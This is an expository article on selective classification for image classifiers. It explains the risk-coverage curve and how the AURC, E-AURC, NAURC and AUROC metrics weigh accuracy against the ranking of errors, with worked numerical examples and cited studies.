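# Selective classification on ImageNet: accuracy, the ranking of errors, and what AURC and NAURC measure

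## Classifiers that may decline to answer

In selective classification, a machine-learning classifier answers only when its confidence is high and abstains otherwise. A hospital might use such a classifier to label the clear cases among its scans and have a radiologist read the rest. Abstaining lowers the error rate among the answered cases but leaves some cases without an answer. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1950s under several names (classification with a reject option, misclassification detection, failure prediction), and much of the recent work measures it on image classifiers.

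Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The convolutional network EfficientNet-V2-XL picks the right category more often than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but it is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When the networks are allowed to skip images, ViT-B/32-SAM can get more than 95% of its answers right while still answering on nearly half of the images, whereas EfficientNet-V2-XL can't reach that accuracy however many images it skips.

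### ImageNet and the usual confidence score

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images. Most papers use the name to mean a subset built for an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, and had crowdsourced workers check them. Each image has exactly one correct label, even if it shows several things, so an answer that names another object in the picture counts as a mistake.

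The 2012 version has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept back. Researchers therefore tend to treat the validation set as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the network's single predicted class matches the label, and top-1 error is the remainder. (The competition itself mainly used top-5 error, which forgives a network if the label is anywhere among its five best guesses.)

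For each image, a network of this kind produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the predicted class is simply the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\text{softmax}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(z_1) + \exp(z_2) + \dots + \exp(z_C)}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, the softmax outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The largest output, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the usual confidence score. Although the MSP has the form of a probability, the softmax formula does not ensure that a network with an MSP of 0.867 is right 86.7% of the time. That has to be checked against data.

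### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

A selective classifier combines a classifier $h$, which assigns a class to every input $x$, with a confidence score $g$, which assigns a number to that prediction. Given an adjustable threshold $t$, the system outputs $h(x)$ if $g(x) \ge t$ and abstains otherwise.

Two quantities describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs only. On a test set of $N$ images with labels $y_i$,

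$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge t], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne y_i]\;\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge t]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ge t]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second formula counts every mistake equally, a convention that goes by the name of 0/1 loss.

Moving the threshold trades one quantity against the other. Take ten images, sorted from the most to the least confident prediction, and suppose that the fifth, ninth and tenth predictions are wrong. Lowering $t$ step by step lets the images in one at a time:

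| Coverage | Mistakes among the answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Its right-hand end is always the classifier's ordinary error rate, because at full coverage the classifier answers for every image. The rest of the curve depends only on how the scores rank the images, not on the scores' values.

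The curve need not fall steadily as coverage shrinks. In the table, cutting coverage from 80% to 50% raises selective risk, because it discards three correct answers and keeps the mistake. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows a similar effect on a much larger scale for EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose selective risk never drops below 5% and, at low coverage, rises as the network answers less. The network gives some of its mistakes its very highest confidence, so no threshold can remove them without also removing nearly everything else.

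Users with a target error rate can use the curve to find coverage at a target accuracy, the largest coverage at which the answered inputs reach that accuracy (some papers call it SAC, for selective accuracy constraint). For the ten images and a target of 85%, it is 80%. For ImageNet and a target of 98%, Cattelan and Silva report 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM and 61.9% for a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, with the MSP as its score, it is zero. Other users may have a fixed amount of human help available, so they start from a coverage and use the same curve to find the lowest risk they can reach. Researchers who want one number for the whole curve commonly use the area under it, AURC.

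In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" and named the risk-coverage trade-off. They studied an idealised setting in which some rule in a known family classifies everything perfectly, and asked how much coverage a learner can keep if it must never make a mistake. Their strategy is to answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. If the family is finite, the share of inputs left unanswered shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to infinite families. Even for linear classifiers, they constructed a case in which a learner that must have zero risk has to abstain on every input. Their strategy doesn't threshold a score, but almost every practical system does, including all those discussed below.

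### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The puzzle is less strange if we distinguish three abilities of a classifier. Accuracy is how often it is right. Ranking is how well its scores place correct answers above mistakes. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right.

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking, have long distinguished knowledge from resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, explain why resolution matters with a multiple-choice exam that penalises wrong answers but not blanks. Two students with equal knowledge can get different marks if one leaves blank exactly the questions she would have got wrong, while the other submits some wrong answers and withholds some right ones. A selective classifier also chooses which inputs to answer,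 and its risk-coverage curve shows how its resolution affects its error rate at each level of coverage.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into $m$ bins by stated confidence (Galil and colleagues used 15), compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions there that are right, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

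Here $|B_j|$ is the number of predictions in bin $j$. An ECE of zero means that the average stated probability in each bin equals the accuracy in that bin.

A model can easily have a perfect ECE even when its confidence scores are useless for ranking its predictions. Galil and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction. All its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But right and wrong answers get the same score, so a threshold either accepts everything or rejects everything. If the user abstains on a random half of the inputs, the error rate on the other half will still be about 5%.

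Their companion example shows the opposite. A second model is right only 40% of the time, and it reports a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is very poor, but with a threshold of 0.5 it answers 40% of the questions without an error. Someone who can pass on doubtful cases may prefer this model, while someone who must act on every case and needs reliable probabilities will want the first.

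A classifier can be well calibrated yet rank its errors poorly, or the reverse, because ranking depends only on the order of the confidence scores and not on their scale. Squaring every confidence score would make a well-calibrated classifier poorly calibrated but leave its risk-coverage curve unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that calibration methods that rescale the scores without reordering them can do little for selective classification, however much they improve the stated probabilities.

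### Chow's rule

There is one situation in which a single score is the best possible. C. K. Chow identified it in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the error rate to the rejection rate under the optimum rule. Suppose that the true probability of each class, given the input, is known. Chow's rule is to answer with the most probable class if its probability is at least $T$, and to abstain otherwise:

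$$\text{answer if } \max_{k} P(k \mid x) \ge T$$

The reasoning is short. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out, the largest class probability is also the probability that the answer is right, so the rule discards the inputs where a mistake is most likely. Any other rule with the same coverage leaves room for a swap. If it accepts an image with a 60% chance of a correct answer and rejects one with an 80% chance, exchanging the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors. When no such exchange is left, the rule that remains is a threshold on the probability of being right. (This holds for 0/1 loss. If some mistakes cost more than others, the quantity to threshold is the expected cost of answering.)

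Chow's formulation assigned a penalty to each abstention. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal when the user instead fixes a target risk or a target coverage. The only differences are the threshold and a provision to accept some inputs at random when many tie exactly at the threshold. Their result also applies to any fixed classifier $h$, however inaccurate. The ideal score orders inputs by the true probability that $h$'s answer is right, so even a mediocre classifier could, in principle, have an optimal confidence score.

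Chow's guarantee holds only with the true class probabilities, which nobody has for photographs. Fumera and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two overlapping classes, where the estimates in the region of overlap are too high for the first class and too low for the second. The rule then accepts doubtful members of the first class and rejects members of the second that it should accept, and no single value of $T$ corrects both errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which performed better than Chow's rule for both classifiers they tried on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for scoring, which favours whichever rule has more thresholds to tune.

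However, the rule depends only on how the probabilities rank the inputs, not on their exact values. If a network always overstated its chance of being correct in the same way, so that a true 70% came out as 85% and a true 80% as 93%, moving the threshold would fully compensate. Errors do harm when they are uneven and rank some inputs above others that are more likely to be classified correctly.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought selective classification to deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that a selective classifier only needs a coherent ranking, which softmax outputs might supply even if, as critics had objected, they are not real probabilities. On ImageNet, they compared the MSP with a more elaborate score, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. At 60% coverage,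 the top-1 error was 10% with the MSP and more than 20% with the other score. They said they knew of no rigorous explanation for why the MSP works. Their main contribution was a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a given error rate with high probability.

### Why accuracy does not secure the ranking

The MSP is the ideal score if the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities, and an adequate one if they merely put images in the right order. High accuracy guarantees neither condition. The ranking depends on how logits compare between images, but accuracy depends only on whether the largest logit within each image belongs to the correct class.

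A small example with two photographs and three classes shows the gap. The network classifies photograph A correctly and photograph B incorrectly. We then multiply only B's logits by five.

| | Logits | Predicted class | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A (right) | 5, 3, 1 | first | 0.87 |
| Photograph B (wrong) | 2, 1.5, 1 | first | 0.51 |
| Photograph B, logits times five | 10, 7.5, 5 | first | 0.92 |

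Before the change, a confidence threshold of 0.7 keeps the correct answer and drops the mistake. Afterwards, the mistake has higher confidence than the correct answer, so any threshold that drops the mistake also drops the correct answer. The predicted classes don't change, so accuracy stays at one out of two. A network could distort its logits like this on thousands of images without changing its top-1 accuracy.

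Training normally does push a network somewhat towards better confidence estimates. The standard objective, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a network for putting low probability on the correct label, and a network that minimised it perfectly over all possible images would output the true class probabilities. Cattelan and Silva suggest that this is why the MSP is so hard to beat for some networks. But developers often tune their networks for validation accuracy instead, and the two versions of photograph B count equally towards accuracy.

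## How AURC is computed and why accuracy weighs so heavily in it

A user who knows what error rate or coverage she needs can look at a single point on the risk-coverage curve. Researchers who develop confidence scores usually know neither. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) noted that the field had no agreed way to compare these scores. They proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better.

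The calculation takes three steps:

1. Sort the test predictions from the most to the least confident.
2. For every $k$ from 1 to $n$, compute the error rate of the top $k$ predictions.
3. Average these $n$ error rates.

In symbols, let $e_j$ be 1 if the prediction at confidence rank $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, with rank 1 the most confident. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

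Each $R_k$ is the selective risk at a coverage of $k/n$.

Two hypothetical classifiers each label ten images. Classifier A is 80% accurate, with mistakes at confidence ranks 4 and 8. Classifier B is 70% accurate, with mistakes at ranks 7, 9 and 10.

| Top $k$ | A: mistakes | A: error rate | B: mistakes | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
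| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.300 |
| **Average (AURC)** | | **0.143** | | **0.079** |

B makes more mistakes than A but has a much lower AURC. A has the lower error rate only in the last row, where both classifiers answer everything.

### What each mistake costs

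A's mistake at rank 4 appears in seven rows of the table. It adds 1/4 to the error rate in the first of them, 1/5 in the next, and so on down to 1/10. We can therefore add up the cost of each mistake separately, by swapping the order of the two sums:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

For ten images the weights are:

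| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.929 | 1.929 | 1.429 | 1.096 | 0.846 | 0.646 | 0.479 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.100 |

Classifier A's errors contribute 1.096 + 0.336 = 1.432, and B's contribute 0.479 + 0.211 + 0.100 = 0.790. Dividing by ten gives 0.143 and 0.079, as before. A's error at rank 4 contributes more than all three of B's combined.

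The weights can even give a much less accurate classifier a lower AURC. A classifier whose only mistake is its most confident prediction has an accuracy of 90% and an AURC of 0.293, while one that gets its six least confident predictions wrong has an accuracy of 40% and an AURC of 0.262.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the version of this formula that holds for an unlimited supply of images. Let $G$ be a prediction's confidence percentile, the share of all predictions that are no more confident than it is. The classifier starts to accept this prediction once coverage reaches $1-G$. From then on, at any coverage $c$, a mistake there counts in proportion to $1/c$, because the accepted set has size $c$. Adding up over all coverages gives

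$$\int_{1-G}^{1} \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G)$$

AURC is the average loss after we multiply each prediction's loss by $-\ln(1-G)$. These weights average exactly 1, which is why Zhou and colleagues describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate. The weight passes 1 at the 63rd percentile of confidence, so mistakes among the most confident 37% of predictions count more than average, and other mistakes count less.

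The weights vary widely on a large test set. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a mistake on the most confident prediction has a weight of 11.4, compared with 4.6 at rank 500, 0.69 at rank 25,000, and 0.11 at rank 45,000. One mistake at rank 500 adds as much to AURC as about 44 mistakes around rank 45,000.

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this emphasis is sensible. As a user raises the threshold, the most confident predictions stay in the accepted set the longest, so a mistake among them affects the risk at nearly every threshold. They used the same weights to train language models, with the reward equal to an answer's weight if it is correct and minus that weight if it is wrong.

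In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the emphasis excessive and propose a different area, AUGRC, to remove it. Their evidence includes a comparison of two systems on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One system was more accurate and ranked its mistakes better, yet it had the worse AURC. Four of its 446 mistakes produced the first four peaks of its risk-coverage curve, all at coverages below about 27%. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind both systems' most confident failures were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

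Whether AURC should penalize confident errors most heavily seems to depend on what those errors are. A network's confident mistakes should be penalized heavily because users who operate at low coverage will encounter them. But when the label is wrong, AURC gives its largest penalty to a correct answer. This can happen on ImageNet because it allows only one correct label per image.

### Random and perfect ranking

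An AURC of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifier is wrong. Two reference values help with this, and both depend only on the overall error rate $r$.

If the confidence scores carry no information, any set of accepted predictions is a random sample, and its expected error rate is the model's overall error rate, $r$. The expected risk-coverage curve is therefore flat at height $r$, and the area under it is $r$. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, uses this flat curve as its random baseline.

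For perfect ranking, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv placed every mistake below every correct answer. Selective risk is zero until coverage reaches $1-r$, where the correct answers run out. Each further prediction is a mistake, so after an extra share $x$ the risk is $x/(1-r+x)$. The area is

$$\int_0^{r} \frac{x}{1-r+x}\,dx = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

They checked this against the exact sum for a network with an error rate of about 29% on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. The integral gave 0.04800 and the sum 0.04802. With the MSP as its confidence score, the network's AURC was about 0.051 above this minimum, or roughly 0.10, compared with 0.29 for random ranking.

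| Error rate $r$ | AURC, random ranking | AURC, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.094 |

Both columns grow with the error rate, and the second grows much faster. For small $r$, the perfect-ranking value is close to $r^2/2$. It grows faster because a less accurate classifier makes more mistakes and also has to place some of them at higher ranks, where each adds more to AURC. At an error rate of 10%, perfect ranking fits every mistake into the lowest tenth of the ranks, while at 40% the mistakes reach almost to the middle.

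The two values also explain the ten-image result. With two mistakes out of ten, A's AURC would be 0.031 with the best possible ranking and 0.2 on average with a random one. A scored 0.143, which is closer to the random average. B scored 0.079, close to its best possible score of 0.065.

### When accuracy outweighs ranking

B overcame a deficit of ten percentage points in accuracy, but larger deficits quickly become impossible to overcome. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but has no ranking ability has an AURC of 0.05. Even with perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 70% of the time has an AURC of 0.0503. The first classifier therefore has a lower AURC than any classifier with an accuracy of 70% or less, however good the other's confidence score is.

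The two models that Galil and colleagues imagined, both of them stock-market forecasters, are an extreme case. The 95% accurate one has no ranking ability, and the 40% accurate one ranks perfectly. Their AURCs are:

- **The 95% model:** 0.05, the value for random ranking.
- **The 40% model:** $0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.233$, the value for perfect ranking. (The paper's appendix prints 0.12, which the formula does not support, so 0.233 is the value to use.)

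The 40% model is more than four times as bad as the 95% model by AURC. Yet it makes no mistakes at any coverage up to 40%, while the 95% model is wrong 5% of the time at every coverage. The 40% model's risk passes 5% at a coverage of about 42% and climbs to 60% at full coverage. All of its AURC comes from coverages above 40%, many of which no sensible user of this model would choose.

AURC's dependence on accuracy is a fault only for some purposes. Someone choosing between two complete systems, with no particular coverage in mind, should care about accuracy, since a system that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to catch. AURC is harder to use for judging whether a confidence score is good. Cutting a network's error rate from 30% to 15% lowers the AURC of a perfect ranking from 0.050 to 0.012 and halves that of a random ranking. Galil and colleagues point out that a better AURC may therefore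 come from higher accuracy or from better ranking, and that a developer can't tell which from AURC alone.

### How well a test set pins the value down

The error rates so far have been exact, but in practice researchers estimate AURC from a finite test set. Zhou and colleagues worked out how far that estimate can be from the true value. The usual calculation is slightly biased. It gives the least confident predictions a little too much weight and the most confident ones too little, because the weight in a sample of $n$ images can't exceed $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, while the true weight has no upper limit. For example, a sample of ten images with six perfectly ranked mistakes gives an AURC of 0.262, while the formula for unlimited data gives 0.233.

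The error in the weights is also very uneven. For a prediction at percentile $G$, the mean squared error of its weight is roughly

$$\frac{G}{n(1-G)+1}$$

On a test set of 1,000 images, this is about 0.001 for the median prediction and 0.09 at the 99th percentile. A sample therefore gives the least accurate measurement for the part of the ranking where errors add most to AURC.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the estimate still converges on the true value, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. The abstract misprints this rate as a much faster one. Going from 1,000 images to ImageNet's 50,000 shrinks the bound five- to sixfold. They also split test sets at random into batches of 8 to 1,024 images and compared the batches with the full set. For the four ImageNet transformers they tried, the mean squared error fell steadily as the batches grew.

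A simpler stand-in from Franc and colleagues, which uses the percentile $G$ itself as the weight, did not converge this way. It underestimated AURC, and doubling it tended to overestimate AURC. Zhou and colleagues showed that the doubled version can still fall below AURC, which Franc and colleagues had said was impossible. When only the most confident of five predictions is wrong, AURC is 0.457 and the doubled stand-in is 0.4.

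Test sets in medicine are often small, so a single image can noticeably change the AURC. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested one network and a two-network ensemble on 917 images of cervical cells, in five folds. When they pooled the folds, the single network's most confident mistake came after 18.3% of the predictions, at about rank 169. By the weights above, that image adds about 0.0018 to the AURC, a quarter of the pooled value of 0.0072.

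Averaging the five folds instead gave 0.0045 for the same network. The two figures differ because Albzour and Lam rescaled the confidence scores separately in each fold, so pooling compares scores that are not on the same scale. For the ensemble, the pooled value was 0.0020 and the fold average 0.0022. The ensemble has the lower AURC either way, but by a much larger margin in the pooled figures. However, it missed more abnormal cells than the single network (14 against 10). AURC does not reflect this because it treats both kinds of mistake alike.

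### Ties and integration rules

Tied confidence scores are one reason two researchers with identical predictions can report different AURCs. The three-step algorithm assumes that no two scores are equal, but a computer rounds the MSP to exactly 1 when one logit is far enough above the rest, and many images can share that value. If the code sorts tied predictions by their position in the file, the AURC depends on the file's order.

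*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes two faults in earlier code. One implementation treated each tied prediction as a separate step, which added considerable noise. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favoured methods with many predictions tied at the highest confidence. The paper's remedy is to carry the last measured risk down to zero coverage.

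When predictions have the same score, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses the expected error rate under a random order within each tied group, so every mistake in the group gets the group's average weight. If Classifier A's predictions at ranks 3 and 4 were tied, its AURC would be 0.143 or 0.177 depending on which came first, and 0.160 under the averaging rule.

Galil and colleagues' 40% model, which uses only two scores, shows how much the convention can matter. A random order within ties gives 0.233. A straight line between its two possible operating points gives 0.18. Assigning each prediction the risk at its own threshold gives 0.36. (None of these is the printed 0.12.)

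The integration rule matters too. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv average the $n$ error rates, as does Gogulapati. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines. Albzour and Lam also use trapezoids but start at a coverage of $1/n$ and divide by the width of that range. The ten-image example gives three pairs of values:

| Rule | Classifier A | Classifier B |
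|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten error rates | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| Trapezoids from 10% to 100% coverage | 0.133 | 0.064 |
| The same, divided by the width of 0.9 | 0.148 | 0.071 |

These differences nearly disappear on 50,000 images, but on a few hundred they can decide a close comparison. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that, for AUGRC, replacing the trapezoidal rule with a plain sum can change the result of a comparison.

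Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, the far left of the curve, because there are no answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* points out that a single missing point can't affect an integral, and Gogulapati's rule is never to replace it with zero. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that convergence problems near zero coverage can make more than that one point unavailable.

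A curve can also stop before it reaches full coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) attempts to reproduce an earlier study of two signals that flag a language model's wrong answers. That study reported the same AURC, 0.311, for both signals. This would make sense if its calculation stopped at 73.7% coverage, because the signals order predictions differently only beyond that point. But the study also reported an AURC of 0.068 for perfect ranking, which fits neither range. With 63% accuracy, perfect ranking should give about 0.01 on the shortened range and 0.079 on the full one. The reproduction stopped trying to reconstruct the original code and reported AURC over both ranges, breaking ties at random and averaging over 50 draws.

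### Curves that cross

Even a perfectly measured AURC can mislead when two risk-coverage curves cross, because each classifier is then the better choice for some users. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL has a lower AURC on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, but only ViT-B/32-SAM can reach 95% accuracy by abstaining. A user who needs 95% accuracy and chooses the network with the lower AURC would therefore pick one that can't reach it.

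Galil and colleagues suggest that users who know which coverages they need should average the risk over those coverages only. For their two stock-market models, averaging over coverages of 40% and below reverses the ranking, because the 95% model's average risk is still 0.05 and the 40% model's is 0.

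## Measures that try to separate ranking from accuracy

AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking. In the paper that introduced it, Geifman and colleagues also proposed a corrected version, excess AURC (E-AURC). They used E-AURC for their own comparisons because they wanted a measure comparable across problems. Later researchers criticized this correction and proposed others.

### E-AURC

E-AURC is AURC minus the value that the same predictions would have under perfect ranking. With an error rate of $r$,

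$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \bigl[r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the part of AURC that no confidence score could remove, because even a perfectly ranked classifier has to accept its mistakes once it has accepted all its correct predictions. The rest is due to imperfect ranking. In the ten-image example, classifier A scores 0.143 − 0.031 = 0.112 and classifier B scores 0.079 − 0.065 = 0.014. E-AURC also scores the two stock-market models sensibly, giving 0 to the 40% accurate model with perfect ranking and 0.049 to the 95% accurate model with no ranking ability.

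Galil and colleagues showed where it fails using two hypothetical classifiers, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Both assign the same confidence to every prediction, so neither can rank its answers, and a pure measure of ranking should give them the same score.

| | AURC | AURC under perfect ranking | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% accurate | 0.800 | 0.478 | 0.322 |
| 80% accurate | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.179 |

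(The paper prints 0.318 and 0.178.) The subtraction gives every perfect ranking a score of 0, but the score of a classifier with no ranking ability still depends on its error rate $r$. That score is $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.179 at 20%, and peaks at 0.368 when the error rate is about 63%.

Galil and colleagues conclude that E-AURC favours accurate models. This holds for error rates below the peak, which covers most networks people would use. Above the peak, E-AURC favours less accurate models. A 5% accurate classifier that can't rank its answers scores 0.150, which is better than the score of the 80% accurate classifier in the table.

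### NAURC

Cattelan and Silva fixed the other end of the scale as well. They divide E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Perfect ranking now scores 0 and random ranking scores 1, whatever the error rate. The 20% and 80% accurate classifiers both get exactly 1. In the ten-image example, A gets 0.66 and B gets 0.06, so A's ranking is about a third of the way from random to perfect and B's is nearly perfect.

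Research on language models often uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines PRR from the same three areas, and it equals 1 − NAURC. A's PRR is therefore 0.34 and B's is 0.94. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which studies language models that call software tools, computes PRR only up to a fixed share of rejected inputs instead of over the full curve, so its PRR can disagree with NAURC.

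NAURC's formula fixes only the two end points of its scale, so accuracy may still affect the scores of real classifiers, which lie between them. Cattelan and Silva nevertheless describe NAURC as insensitive to the classifier's accuracy. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), which uses NAURC to compare confidence scores across several models, also says that it factors accuracy out.

We can test the claim by changing the error rate while keeping the ranking "the same", which can mean two things. One is that the mistakes keep the same distribution across the ranking. Suppose they are always spread evenly over the least confident half of the images. The average AURC weight in that half is $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.307, so an error rate of $r$ gives an AURC of about $0.307r$.

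Another option is to fix how well the score separates correct answers from mistakes. Suppose that a threshold that accepts a share $u$ of the correct answers always accepts a share $u^3$ of the mistakes, so a threshold that accepts half of the correct answers also accepts an eighth of the mistakes. Integrating the resulting risk-coverage curves gives the second row of the table.

| NAURC at an error rate of | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
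|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes spread evenly over the least confident half | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Same separation of right from wrong | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In the first row, NAURC falls by almost two thirds although the mistakes follow the same rule throughout. This makes some sense, because mistakes already fill four fifths of the lower half at an error rate of 40%, and at 50% they would fill all of it and the ranking would be perfect. In the second row, NAURC hardly changes. So the claim is roughly right if "ranking" means separation, and wrong if it means the position of the mistakes. When two networks differ greatly in accuracy, it would be wise to check a difference in NAURC against a second measure before calling it a difference in ranking.

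NAURC also has no fixed maximum. Values above 1 mean that the ranking is worse than random, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* notes for some of its results. If a classifier is more confident in all its mistakes than in any of its correct predictions, NAURC is 3.4 at an error rate of 10% and 2.2 at 40%. A few networks with very bad rankings can therefore strongly affect the average NAURC of a large group.

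For a single classifier, $r$ and the perfect-ranking value are constants, so AURC, E-AURC and NAURC always put competing confidence scores in the same order. NAURC is easier to interpret, but it keeps AURC's heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

### AUROC

Galil and colleagues preferred AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random ranking, and its definition does not use the risk-coverage curve.

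Classifier A has eight correct answers and two mistakes, which makes 16 pairs. Three correct answers rank above the mistake at rank 4 and six above the mistake at rank 8, so 9 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.56. Classifier B has 21 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (its mistake at rank 7 ranks above the correct answer at rank 8), so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95.

Psychologists have measured the same thing for decades with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by their total, leaving out ties. Without ties,

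$$\gamma = 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$$

For A, gamma is (9 − 7)/16 = 0.125. Converting gamma to AUROC allows a rough comparison between models and people. Galil and colleagues did this for several studies of human confidence and found that the AUROCs tended to fall between 0.6 and 0.75, although some were much lower.

The definition of AUROC does not include the error rate. In the second test above, where the separation stayed the same, AUROC is 0.75 at all three error rates. In the first test, where only the positions of the mistakes were fixed, AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.81 to 0.92 as the error rate grows, so under that condition it depends on accuracy, as NAURC does.

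AUROC and AURC can disagree even when accuracy is the same. Suppose that a different confidence score moved A's two mistakes from ranks 4 and 8 to ranks 3 and 10:

| Ranks of the two mistakes | AUROC | AURC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0.56 | 0.143 | 0.66 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.153 | 0.72 |

The new score has a better AUROC because AUROC weights every misordered pair equally, and one mistake moved down two places while the other moved up only one. It has a worse AURC because moving a mistake one place near the top of the ranking changes AURC much more than moving it one place near the bottom.

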